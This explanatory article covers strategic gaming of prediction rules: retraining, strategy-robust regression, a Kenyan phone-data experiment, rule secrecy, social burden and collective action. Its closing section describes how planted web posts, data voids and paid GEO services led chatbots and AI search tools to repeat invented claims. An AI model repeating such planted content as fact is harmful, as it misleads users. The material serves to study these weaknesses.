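If the coefficients of two rules differ by d, the data that the rules produce differ by at most ε × d, where ε is the *sensitivity*. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the coefficients move away from their best values on a fixed set of data, and β limits how much a shift in the data can change the steepness of the error. Retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the rule, compared with how sharply the error rises away from the best coefficients.

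Under this condition, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by εβ/γ or less. In the lender's first example, the distance to the stable slope shrank in this way, from 0.24 to 0.12 and then to 0.06. If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The stable rule is the best one only for the data it produces, which is why Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule beat it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the coefficients of the stable rule and the best rule differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much a shift in one person's data can change the error on that person. If people hardly respond, a designer who keeps retraining will end up close to the best rule.

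If people respond strongly, retraining can fail badly. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a designer who uses three features when half the population finds manipulation ten times as easy as the other half. The table gives each rule's squared error on the data used to fit it and after people respond.

| Rule | Error on its training data | Error after people respond |
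|---|---|---|
| Rule from clean data | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First refit | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second refit | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

After 1,000 refits, the designer was still alternating between two bad rules, each of which looked accurate on its own training data. The *strategy-robust* rule, which anticipates the manipulation, does far better in use, although it looks much worse in training. It is still not very accurate. Giving everyone the same prediction would produce an error of about 10, so most of the features' potential predictive value is lost.

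A simple change to retraining would have prevented most of the damage. In the appendix to the journal version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) refit the rule on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round. The error falls to about 10 by the second refit and eventually to 7.19, almost as good as the strategy-robust rule. In this simulation, a designer who can tolerate two rounds of very poor predictions doesn't need to know anything about the costs of manipulation, but two such rounds would probably be too many for a lender with two-year loans.

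### Putting the response inside the regression

Björkegren and colleagues start from least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule. Let x be the list of a person's natural features, meaning what the data would show if nothing depended on them, and let z be what the person chooses to show. The rule gives a score of a + b′z, where b is the list of coefficients and b′z means each coefficient times its feature, added up. The person chooses z to make

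a + b′z − ½(z − x)′C(z − x)

as large as possible. C is a table of manipulation costs. Its diagonal contains the cost of moving each feature, and its other entries allow for cases where moving one feature makes another easier or harder to move. As in the lender's example, the person stops when the extra cost, C(z − x), equals the extra gain, b, which gives

z = x + C⁻¹b.

With a single feature, C⁻¹b is the familiar shift of b/c. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimise the average of (y − a − b′x)², where y is the outcome. The strategy-robust rule minimises the same thing with z in place of x:

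average of [y − a − b′(x + C⁻¹b)]².

Gaming is easier for some people than for others, and the designer can't see who they are. The computer therefore draws many possible levels of difficulty for each person from an estimated distribution and averages the error over them.

Training a predictor to expect manipulation usually reduces the weight on features that people can easily change, but it can also increase it. In one simulation in Björkegren and colleagues' appendix, the people whom the designer wants to reward are also the best at gaming. The strategy-robust rule has an error of 10.4 after manipulation, compared with 24.6 for an ordinary rule on clean data, because the manipulation reveals who those people are.

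### Why LASSO can keep the wrong feature

LASSO, the penalised regression described earlier, drops the features that contribute least to prediction in the training data, regardless of how easily people can change them.

Suppose that a lender predicts y = 1.4 × texts + 1 × calls. The two features are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Shifting texts by m costs m²/2 for half the applicants and one-seventh as much for the other half. Shifting calls costs everyone 30 times as much as shifting texts. If b₁ and b₂ are the slopes on texts and calls, and the lender corrects the intercept, the error is

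(1.4 − b₁)² + (1 − b₂)² + 9(b₁² + b₂²/30)².

The last term comes from the fact that people shift by different amounts. Nearly all of it is due to texts.

| Rule | Slope on texts | Slope on calls | Error on clean data | Error after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 35.8 |
| LASSO, keeping one feature | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Calls alone | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

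As the penalty grows, LASSO shrinks both slopes by the same amount, so the smaller slope, the one on calls, reaches zero first. This leaves the lender with texts, the feature that people can fake. With texts alone, the lender cannot get the error below 2.2, whereas calls alone would give 2.0.

The strategy-robust rule does better than either because it still uses some of the information in texts, with a slope of 0.36 that is too small to provoke much manipulation. A lender who banned every feature that people can manipulate would lose that information.

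### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

All of this requires an estimate of C. Björkegren and colleagues believe they were the first to estimate it and test the resulting rules on real people. They worked in Kenya, where apps lend small sums based on how applicants use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Gaming was already a problem by 2015, when Bloomberg reported that a swindler had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, taken 30,000 dollars in one day and vanished.

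Financial regulations stopped the economists from making loans themselves, so they built an app called Smart Sensing that paid people according to what it predicted about them. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, the battery level and which other apps people used, but not what anyone said or wrote.

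Each Wednesday, the app offered every participant a new challenge. In control weeks, people received a fixed payment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour and the data reflected what they normally did. In other weeks, the app paid for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A random draw decided the behaviour and the rate, and some people lost money for each call or text.

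The random draw made it possible to estimate costs, because any consistent difference in behaviour between people offered high and low rewards must come from the reward. Without random assignment, comparing rewarded and unrewarded people could mislead, since people who make a lot of calls might be keener to accept a reward for calling. Under the model, a reward of b changes the behaviour by b/c on average, so dividing b by the average change gives an estimate of c.

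| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Extra actions a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easy to manipulate and calls were harder, especially incoming ones, which depend on someone else. Patterns, such as the average length of calls or how much texting varied from day to day, were harder still. People near the top of the range in gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those near the bottom. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9 per cent.

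Some of these cost estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led people to send an estimated 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1, so the true number could be far lower or higher. The assumption that behaviour changes in proportion to the reward fitted the data fairly well, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

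From November 2019 to January 2020, the app tested complete predictors. A typical message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed that the user had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone intelligent, married or good with technology. The app used either a LASSO rule or a strategy-robust one, chosen at random, and whether the user could see the rule was also random. Those who could see it got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what each change would earn.

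The two income rules differed mainly in how they treated texts. The LASSO rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It dropped the reward for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 cents for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

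The next table combines all the characteristics the app predicted. The errors are typical differences, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the true characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the LASSO rules by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the rule and also switching to the strategy-robust version would have raised the error by only 9.3 per cent relative to the hidden LASSO rule (standard error 4.2 points). The error values in Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 appendix match these figures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version, put the second figure at about 8 per cent.

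The 9.3 per cent figure compares two different rules. When disclosed, the strategy-robust rule lost about 11 per cent of the accuracy it had when hidden, still half the LASSO rule's loss.

When both rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower, and a gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were 3.68 and 3.48 dollars. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

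People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrongly. Across all the challenges, their behaviour moved in the direction that the rule rewarded only 38.5 per cent of the time. When people could see the rule, this rose to 75.4 per cent, though most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

Björkegren and colleagues' appendix contains two reasons to treat the 23 per cent with caution. First, they chose characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed noticeably, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this favours cases that are unusually sensitive to manipulation. Second, some participants had already been paid to change the same behaviours that the rules used. Without those people, the strategy-robust rule still has a lower error than the LASSO rule when both are disclosed (4.11 against 4.68), but the LASSO rule's error is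 higher when it is hidden (5.12) than when it is disclosed. The 5.12 estimate is very noisy, so this may mean little. Still, the check supports the strategy-robust rule's advantage much better than it supports the claim that disclosure raises the LASSO rule's error.

The model of behaviour was also too pessimistic about the disclosed LASSO rules. It predicted an error of 7.78 dollars, and the actual error was 4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rules, 4.02, was close to the actual 4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by steering away from rules that encourage manipulation, so it may not need precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate.

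### Weak features and simpler remedies

Even without manipulation, the phone data predicted income and intelligence poorly. Björkegren and colleagues report that ten features together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. Compared with the best rule on clean data, paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error by only slightly more than 1 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that anticipating manipulation limits the damage, but it can't show how much accuracy the method would preserve in a predictor that works well.

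It's also unclear how much of the benefit requires the full method. One alternative is to let LASSO choose only from the half of the features that are hardest to manipulate. In simulations based on the Kenyan costs, this gives an income error of $3.60 after disclosure, compared with $3.59 for the strategy-robust rule and $3.88 for ordinary LASSO. But when predicting intelligence, the restricted rule is slightly worse than ordinary LASSO. Designers would also still need at least a rough ranking of features by how hard they are to manipulate.

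A survey might provide an estimate of how people would change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the experimental results and greatly understated the differences between behaviours. Even so, in simulations, a rule for predicting income based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with the costs measured in the experiment. The guesses did not improve the rule for predicting intelligence.

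### Bigger stakes, changing costs and friends who help

Participants in Kenya who could see the rule earned less than 4 dollars a week on average, which is close to the size of a typical phone loan there but tiny compared with a mortgage. The model assumes that a reward ten times as large produces ten times the shift. People applying for a mortgage might instead do something that hardly anyone would do for 4 dollars, such as paying a specialist or buying 30 SIM cards.

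The rules were also unusually simple, with at most three features and a payment that rose smoothly with the score, so they could be explained on a small phone screen. Many real lenders use hundreds of features and a cut-off, and people may respond less accurately to a formula they can't follow. Costs estimated from smooth payments may also not predict what people near a cut-off will do.

As in the lending example, costs can also change after the designer measures them, for instance if a phone company starts offering unlimited free texts. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating some costs from market prices, so that a designer could update them when the price of a call changes. That wouldn't help with a new trick that has no market price.

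The model assumes that people change their own features through their own effort, but friends can help by calling each other. One of the online workers in the survey pointed out that he could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. In the experiment, participants received different challenges each week, so a person's friends rarely had the same reason to call. If a national lender announced that it rewarded incoming calls, any two applicants could ring each other and both would gain. Incoming calls would probably then be much easier to fake than they were in the experiment.

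Like the earlier lending models, the method treats every response as manipulation. That is reasonable for texts, since sending fewer doesn't make anyone richer, but less so for savings.

### Do people respond as the models assume?

The formula z = x + C⁻¹b describes someone who understands the rule and responds to each coefficient in proportion. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh) considers people who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies found signs of this. These mistakes can help or hurt the designer. An applicant who wastes effort on a feature that hardly matters does little damage, but one who overestimates the weight of an easily faked feature will distort it more than a rational applicant would.

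Field experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for applicants. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) gave language models profiles of people seeking jobs, loans, college places and public assistance, and asked for advice on getting a better decision. In most settings, the advice moved applicants' scores in the direction that theoretical models predict. It usually didn't achieve the largest possible gain, and it spread effort over more features than the theoretical best response does.

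Simulating applicants with a language model is an inexpensive way to look for weaknesses in a rule before announcing it. It can't replace the Kenyan payments as a way to measure how hard manipulation is, because a language model that recommends making more calls doesn't have to make them. The simulated applicants may also become more realistic because real applicants can now ask a chatbot what to change. Easy access to the same advice would make manipulation easier for everyone, but it might also make people more alike in their ability to manipulate the rule, which would make their manipulation easier to correct for.

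## Does secrecy help, and who pays for the defences?

An organisation can keep its rule secret instead of estimating what manipulation costs. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and it hides both the formula and each taxpayer's score. If it published the formula, people who learned that it rarely audits returns like theirs could cheat more safely. Cofone and Strandburg report in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that police forces, credit bureaus and insurers make the same argument. The Kenyan experiment gives this argument some support, since both kinds of rule made larger errors when people could see them. Secrecy may also save honest people money, because they can't spend it on meeting a requirement they don't know about.

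### Who finds out anyway

Even when a rule is secret, people can learn from its visible results. *Carnival Booth* (2002), by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, describes how terrorists could beat a secret system that picks airline passengers for extra screening. Without knowing the formula, a group could send each member on several harmless flights, note whom the system never picks, and give those members the real mission.

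The people with the most reason to learn a rule are often the ones its designer most wants to catch. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) discusses guidelines that told American police to look for signs of a drug courier, such as a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A large smuggling network makes enough trips to work out which signs matter, and can then tell its drivers to avoid them. An innocent driver has little reason to learn the signs, since she risks only a short delay. Once the network has adapted, more of the searches fall on petty smugglers and innocent people.

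Insiders can learn a secret rule without experimenting. In Colombia, welfare scores began to cluster at the cut-off after the government explained the formula to local officials. Frequent changes make a secret rule harder to learn, but Bambauer and Zarsky point out that such changes favour people with the money and persistence to keep working it out.

### When hiding a rule makes it less accurate

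The lender in the earlier savings example wanted to approve people with savings of at least 10. Applicants would inflate their savings by up to 2 to get a loan, so the lender announced a threshold of 12 and sorted everyone correctly. Suppose it now keeps the threshold at 12 but hides it, and applicants share what they know and guess that it is 11. Someone with 10 adds 1 and is refused. Someone with 11.5 sees no need to add anything and is also refused. The lender therefore refuses every good borrower with less than 12.

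If applicants guess 13 instead, those with between 10 and 11 think they can't reach it and give up. The lender again refuses people who would have repaid, and makes no other errors.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity", and gives a condition under which it must be positive. Suppose a public rule gets 5 people in 100 wrong, and hiding it changes the result for 20 of the 100. At most 5 of those changes can correct an error, so at least 15 create one, and the error rate rises from 5 per cent to at least 15 per cent.

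This shows that a rule designed for people who know it can fail when they have to guess it. Secrecy can still help in some cases. If a lender could hide its rule completely and applicants didn't try to guess it, the lender would set the bar at 10 and make no errors.

### What disclosure gives away

Cofone and Strandburg think organisations overstate the danger. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming, they argue, only under four conditions:

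- The feature is only loosely tied to what the decision maker cares about.
- People are able to change it.
- Changing it, along with any other features that have to change too, costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change doesn't make them more deserving of that decision.

Many disclosures fail this test. A parole board may care about violent crime but use a model that predicts re-arrest, because that is what the records contain. Publishing this gives prisoners nothing to manipulate, and it lets critics ask whether re-arrest is a fair substitute. Similarly, if an employer discloses that it prefers tall people for stacking shelves, a short applicant can't change her height, but she can object that the lower shelves need stacking too.

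Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that organisations can often publish a list of features without their weights. An applicant who has to change many features at once, without knowing how they combine, will seldom find it worth the effort. Withholding the weights gives less protection against people who can test the rule repeatedly, as the spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments did. One borrower can't submit 3,000 loan applications, but a broker who handles hundreds a year can probably learn a lot about the rule.

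The argument also relies on the data being hard to falsify. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks can disclose how they assess mortgages because nobody can game features such as income and liquid assets. But income was easy to inflate on the American subprime loans that required no proof of it. Whether a feature is safe to disclose therefore depends on who records it and whether anyone checks it.

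Suspicion of the organisations seems well founded. An organisation with a careless or biased rule has its own reasons to hide it, and can use the threat of gaming as a respectable excuse. Suppose a software company picks applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to. It has to keep this secret, because anyone can buy a subscription. If it used grades in programming courses instead, it could publish the rule, and applicants who responded by studying would become better employees.

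### What EU law requires organisations to explain

People who lose a loan or a job because of a prediction also have a claim to know why, even if explaining it makes predictions less accurate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision affects them significantly. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

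In February 2025 the court explained what the right involves, in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used their personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

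The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A refused borrower might learn, for instance, that she would have got the loan with two fewer credit cards. Someone who wanted to game the rule would ask for the same information. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, such an explanation is risky only if she can easily change the feature without becoming a better borrower.

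The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### What qualified people pay

Raising the threshold for approval works without secrecy, but it makes people who already deserve approval pay to prove it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this as the *social burden*, which is the minimum that a deserving person would have to spend to be approved, averaged over all such people.

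Suppose two groups each have eight people, with savings of 7, 8, 9 and so on up to 14. As before, people with at least 10 will repay, and approval is worth 3 to everyone. Making savings look 1 higher costs 1 in group A, whose members can borrow from relatives, and 3 in group B. Members of A will therefore inflate their savings by as much as 3, and members of B by at most 1. The lender has to use the same bar for both groups.

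| Bar | Approved but won't repay | Refused but would repay | Social burden, A | Social burden, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 from A, 1 from B | None | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 from A | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1 from A | 1 from B | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 13 | None | 2 from B | 1.2 | 3.6 |

A lender who loses more from a bad loan than from turning away a good borrower will set the bar at 13. It then makes no bad loans but wrongly refuses two people, both in group B. The burden on B is always three times the burden on A, so each rise in the bar widens the gap between them. In general, if B's costs are κ times A's and the qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden.

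Milli and colleagues prove that whenever a lender gets better results by adjusting its clean-data bar to anticipate gaming, it increases the social burden. Frankel and Kartik's flatter rule had the opposite effect because it reduced the reward for a higher figure, which gave applicants less reason to spend money on manipulation. A lender who raises the bar leaves the reward unchanged but makes applicants reach a higher figure to get it.

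Groups can also differ in their features. In a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher score cutoff would therefore burden them more, even if raising a score by one point were equally hard for everyone. The researchers assumed how hard this was rather than measuring it, so their results show which group would bear the greater burden, but not how much.

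Milli and colleagues would often choose a threshold between the one set on clean data and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may be the least able to provide evidence of their need, but false claims use up supplies that others need.

Other defences also have drawbacks. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a predictor that relies on hard-to-change features, such as postcode or occupation, may make more errors against people in poor areas or manual jobs. They also imagine a college that lets applicants decline to state their race. If white applicants decline because they expect a disadvantage, the college may start to treat everyone who declines as white, which would hurt minority applicants who declined for the sake of privacy.

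### Why a subsidy can fail to help

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) finds that subsidising group B can make a decision maker more accurate and reduce the errors that favour the richer group. In some cases, however, the subsidy leaves both groups worse off.

The same table shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender cares more about reaching good borrowers than about avoiding bad loans, and so starts with a bar of 11. It then pays half of group B's costs, cutting them from 3 to 1.5 per unit. Members of B can now add 2, so the lender can raise the bar to 12 without losing any of the good borrowers. It makes one bad loan instead of two, and gains overall if avoiding the other bad loan is worth more than the subsidy.

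The person in B with savings of 10 used to add 1 at a cost of 3, and now adds 2 for the same total cost. The person in B with 11 used to pay nothing and now pays 1.5. Nobody in B gains, and the people in A with 9, 10 and 11 each pay 1 more than before. The subsidy would have helped if the lender had left the bar at 11, so anyone who wants to help group B has to control the bar as well as the subsidy.

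### When a response is improvement

So far, the applicants' spending has produced nothing useful. If they had responded by saving more, a higher bar might have been justified. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan examine when a designer can choose weights that reward useful effort over gaming.

Suppose an hour of studying raises a pupil's test and homework marks by 2 points each. An hour of cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying homework raises only the homework mark, by 3. If the teacher counts only the test, cheating raises the pupil's grade by 3 points an hour and studying raises it by 2. If the teacher counts test and homework equally, studying still raises the grade by 2, but cheating and copying raise it by only 1.5 each, so studying is the best choice even if the teacher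 catches nobody.

This fails if cheating and copying become too easy. If each adds 5 points an hour to its mark, a pupil who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on both marks, more than an hour of studying would add to either. No choice of weights can then make studying the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same kind of limit applies in general. They also show that if any rule that never penalises a higher mark can reward a given kind of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

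The teacher in this example knows what an hour of studying does, but a lender often doesn't know how an applicant's actions affect repayment. In the earlier example, closing some credit lines did nothing for repayment, because having few was only a sign of a careful borrower. If having many had instead tempted people to overspend, closing some would have helped, yet the lender's past records might have looked the same. Someone who could always say which rule would improve repayment could therefore also say what causes repayment. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) show formally in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes.

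A model that uses only features that cause the outcome can predict poorly. The main example in Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, is PhD admissions. Maths courses improve research ability, whereas recommendation letters are a result of it. Yet admissions committees rely heavily on letters because they reflect ability from every source, including sources that application forms don't cover.

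Rewarding a result can also encourage people to improve its cause. In a simple model from Yan and colleagues, coursework raises ability, and ability raises the strength of an applicant's letters:

ability = coursework + other causes

letters = α × ability + noise.

An applicant can put effort a₁ into coursework and a₂ into flattering referees, with a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1. If the college rewards only coursework, the applicant sets a₁ = 1 and ability rises by 1. If it rewards only reference letters, and coursework improves them three times as much as the same amount of flattery (α = 3), the applicant's best choice is a₁ ≈ 0.95 and a₂ ≈ 0.32, so ability rises by about 0.95.

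If the college uses letters, applicants' ability improves almost as much, and the college's predictions may be much more accurate. Suppose the variances of coursework, the other causes and the noise are 1, 4 and 9. Once the college subtracts the shift that every applicant makes, predicting ability from letters alone has a mean squared error of 0.83, compared with 4 from coursework alone. Letters work less well if they barely reflect ability. At α = 0.5, applicants put more effort into flattery, and ability rises by only 0.45.

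Causal features can be as easy to fake as any others. A higher income helps people repay, but a forged payslip raises only the recorded income. A lender that knows what causes repayment knows which real changes to encourage, but it still has to check that they happened.

### Gaming as correction and protest

Gaming a predictor sometimes makes its decision more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of job applicants who change their names on applications because an employer's model has learned from racially biased hiring. The name was a misleading feature, and hiding it may bring the prediction closer to the applicant's real ability.

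People can also try to make a feature useless to everyone. In 2016, during protests against an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation in the United States, a rumour spread that police were using Facebook to identify protesters. More than a million users, most of them elsewhere, checked in at Standing Rock so that a check-in would no longer identify a protester. The local sheriff's department denied using check-ins, so this may have protected nobody, though it drew attention to the protest.

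Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study how many people such a campaign needs when a company trains a model on their data. Suppose a freelancing website has 10,000 CVs, and 10 of them contain an unusual punctuation mark. If 50 other people add the mark to their CVs and also list themselves as programmers, then at least 50 of the 60 CVs with the mark belong to people listed as programmers. A model trained on this data will probably learn to treat the mark as a sign of a programmer. The 50 people are only 0.5 per cent of the total, but they have most of the CVs with the mark, whereas they would have had almost no effect if they had used a common word.

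Hardt and colleagues trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs and found that very small groups could strongly influence its predictions. The groups' method is much the same as the dictionary attack on spam filters, except that users or workers carry it out instead of an attacker.

Delivery drivers in the United States have tried something similar on a working system. Members of the #DeclineNow forum urged other DoorDash drivers to refuse any order that paid less than about 7 dollars. When a driver refuses an order, the company offers it to somebody else, often for slightly more. A driver who refuses 5 dollars but would have accepted it is hiding her minimum to raise the price. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the forum had about 40,000 members. Members have described better pay, but their accounts do not measure the campaign's effect.

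Dorothee Sigg, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner later modelled the campaign in *Decline Now*. In their model, average pay across all drivers always rises, but those who refuse orders gain only if few enough drivers are waiting. Otherwise the drivers who keep accepting take the better-paid orders that the others' refusals produced. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer compete for orders at once.

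Music fans may find it easier to cooperate, since adding a song to a playlist takes almost no effort. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, by Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024), simulated fans who placed an artist's song at carefully chosen points in their own playlists, using a recommendation model that a large streaming service had published. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in that data. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed. The simulated service could not detect and discount the pattern, but a live one might.

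## How are people gaming chatbots, AI search and AI reviewers?

The freelancers and music fans described above influenced a model through the data it learned from. People can try this with a chatbot too, but they also have a faster method because many chatbots now search the web before answering.

### Two routes into an answer

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on a vast collection of text to predict which words come next. It can answer a question about Plato from that training alone. Text planted on the web affects such an answer only if a developer collects it and trains a model on it, which may take months.

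A chatbot usually has to search the web to answer questions about recent news or local restaurants. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* explains that ChatGPT turns such a question into several web searches, runs them at the same time and writes an answer from the pages it finds. A planted page can affect the answer if any one of those searches returns it.

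Planting works best on questions that few sources discuss. Suppose 200 web pages compare running shoes and a shoe company adds one of its own. A chatbot that reads ten of them at random has a 5 per cent chance of reading the company's page. If that page were the only one on its subject, the chatbot would probably read it and have nothing to compare it with. Researchers call this lack of sources a *data void*. Google has said that about 15 per cent of searches in 2025 were ones nobody had made before, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. A new question can still have a well-documented answer, however.

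*Generative engine optimization*, or GEO, means writing or placing web content so that AI systems repeat or recommend it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). In their tests, adding quotations, statistics and references could make a page up to 40 per cent more prominent in the AI system's answer, while stuffing it with keywords did little. Some GEO may also make the page itself better, for example by adding accurate statistics.

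### An invented hot-dog contest

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not repeat it, though it may not have found the page yet.

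Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, had tried something similar in January with a blog post about a Google update that never happened. She writes in Search Engine Journal that the fake update appeared as fact within 24 hours in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy Germain's trick by publishing an article in which she won a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his story, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

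Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT no longer presented Germain as champion, but one widely reported answer is easy to correct. Germain also found companies manipulating AI answers for money. One brand of cannabis gummies had got the false claim that its products have no side effects into AI answers.

### An invented concept, an invented keyboard and an old argument

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how often planting content works on ten AI search tools, four for the English-language web and six for the Chinese-language web. They first asked each tool 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. For each tool, ordinary users could post on six to ten of the ten most-cited sites.

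For each tool, the researchers picked the most-cited site on which they could publish, which gave them nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and Sohu, a Chinese portal. In April 2026 they posted articles there about an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the much-discussed question of whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in later answers. They then asked every tool five questions a day about each topic for a week.

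Eight of the ten tools, including all four English-language tools, cited the posts about the invented concept. The table counts each tool's answers about that concept from the day the tool first cited one of the posts.

| Tool | Answers | Linked to a planted post | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |

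Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reported on 19 October that the same four tools rarely cited the planted posts on the other two topics. Only Perplexity cited a post about junior programmers, in 4 of 35 answers, and none of the four cited a post about the keyboard. Across the ten tools and three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers linked to a planted post and 75 repeated a planted detail.

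A lack of other sources can't be the whole explanation, because nobody else had written about the keyboard either. Questions about which keyboard to buy may have led the tools to the many pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues could not separate the possible causes, because the topic, the competing pages and the kind of question all changed together. In a follow-up, they wrote posts about ten more invented topics, including foods and places. Nine of the topics reached at least one tool, and the typical topic reached about half of the tools.

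The choice of site seemed to matter more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known places, the researchers put one article on a site that the tools often cited and a matching article on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The often-cited site always got a result first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced nothing within a week. Germain and Ray each succeeded with one article on a personal site, perhaps because other websites already linked to their sites.

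The researchers also paid a Chinese GEO company 14 dollars to publicise an invented scientific technique. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes. Within another hour, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated planted details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

### What the companies have changed

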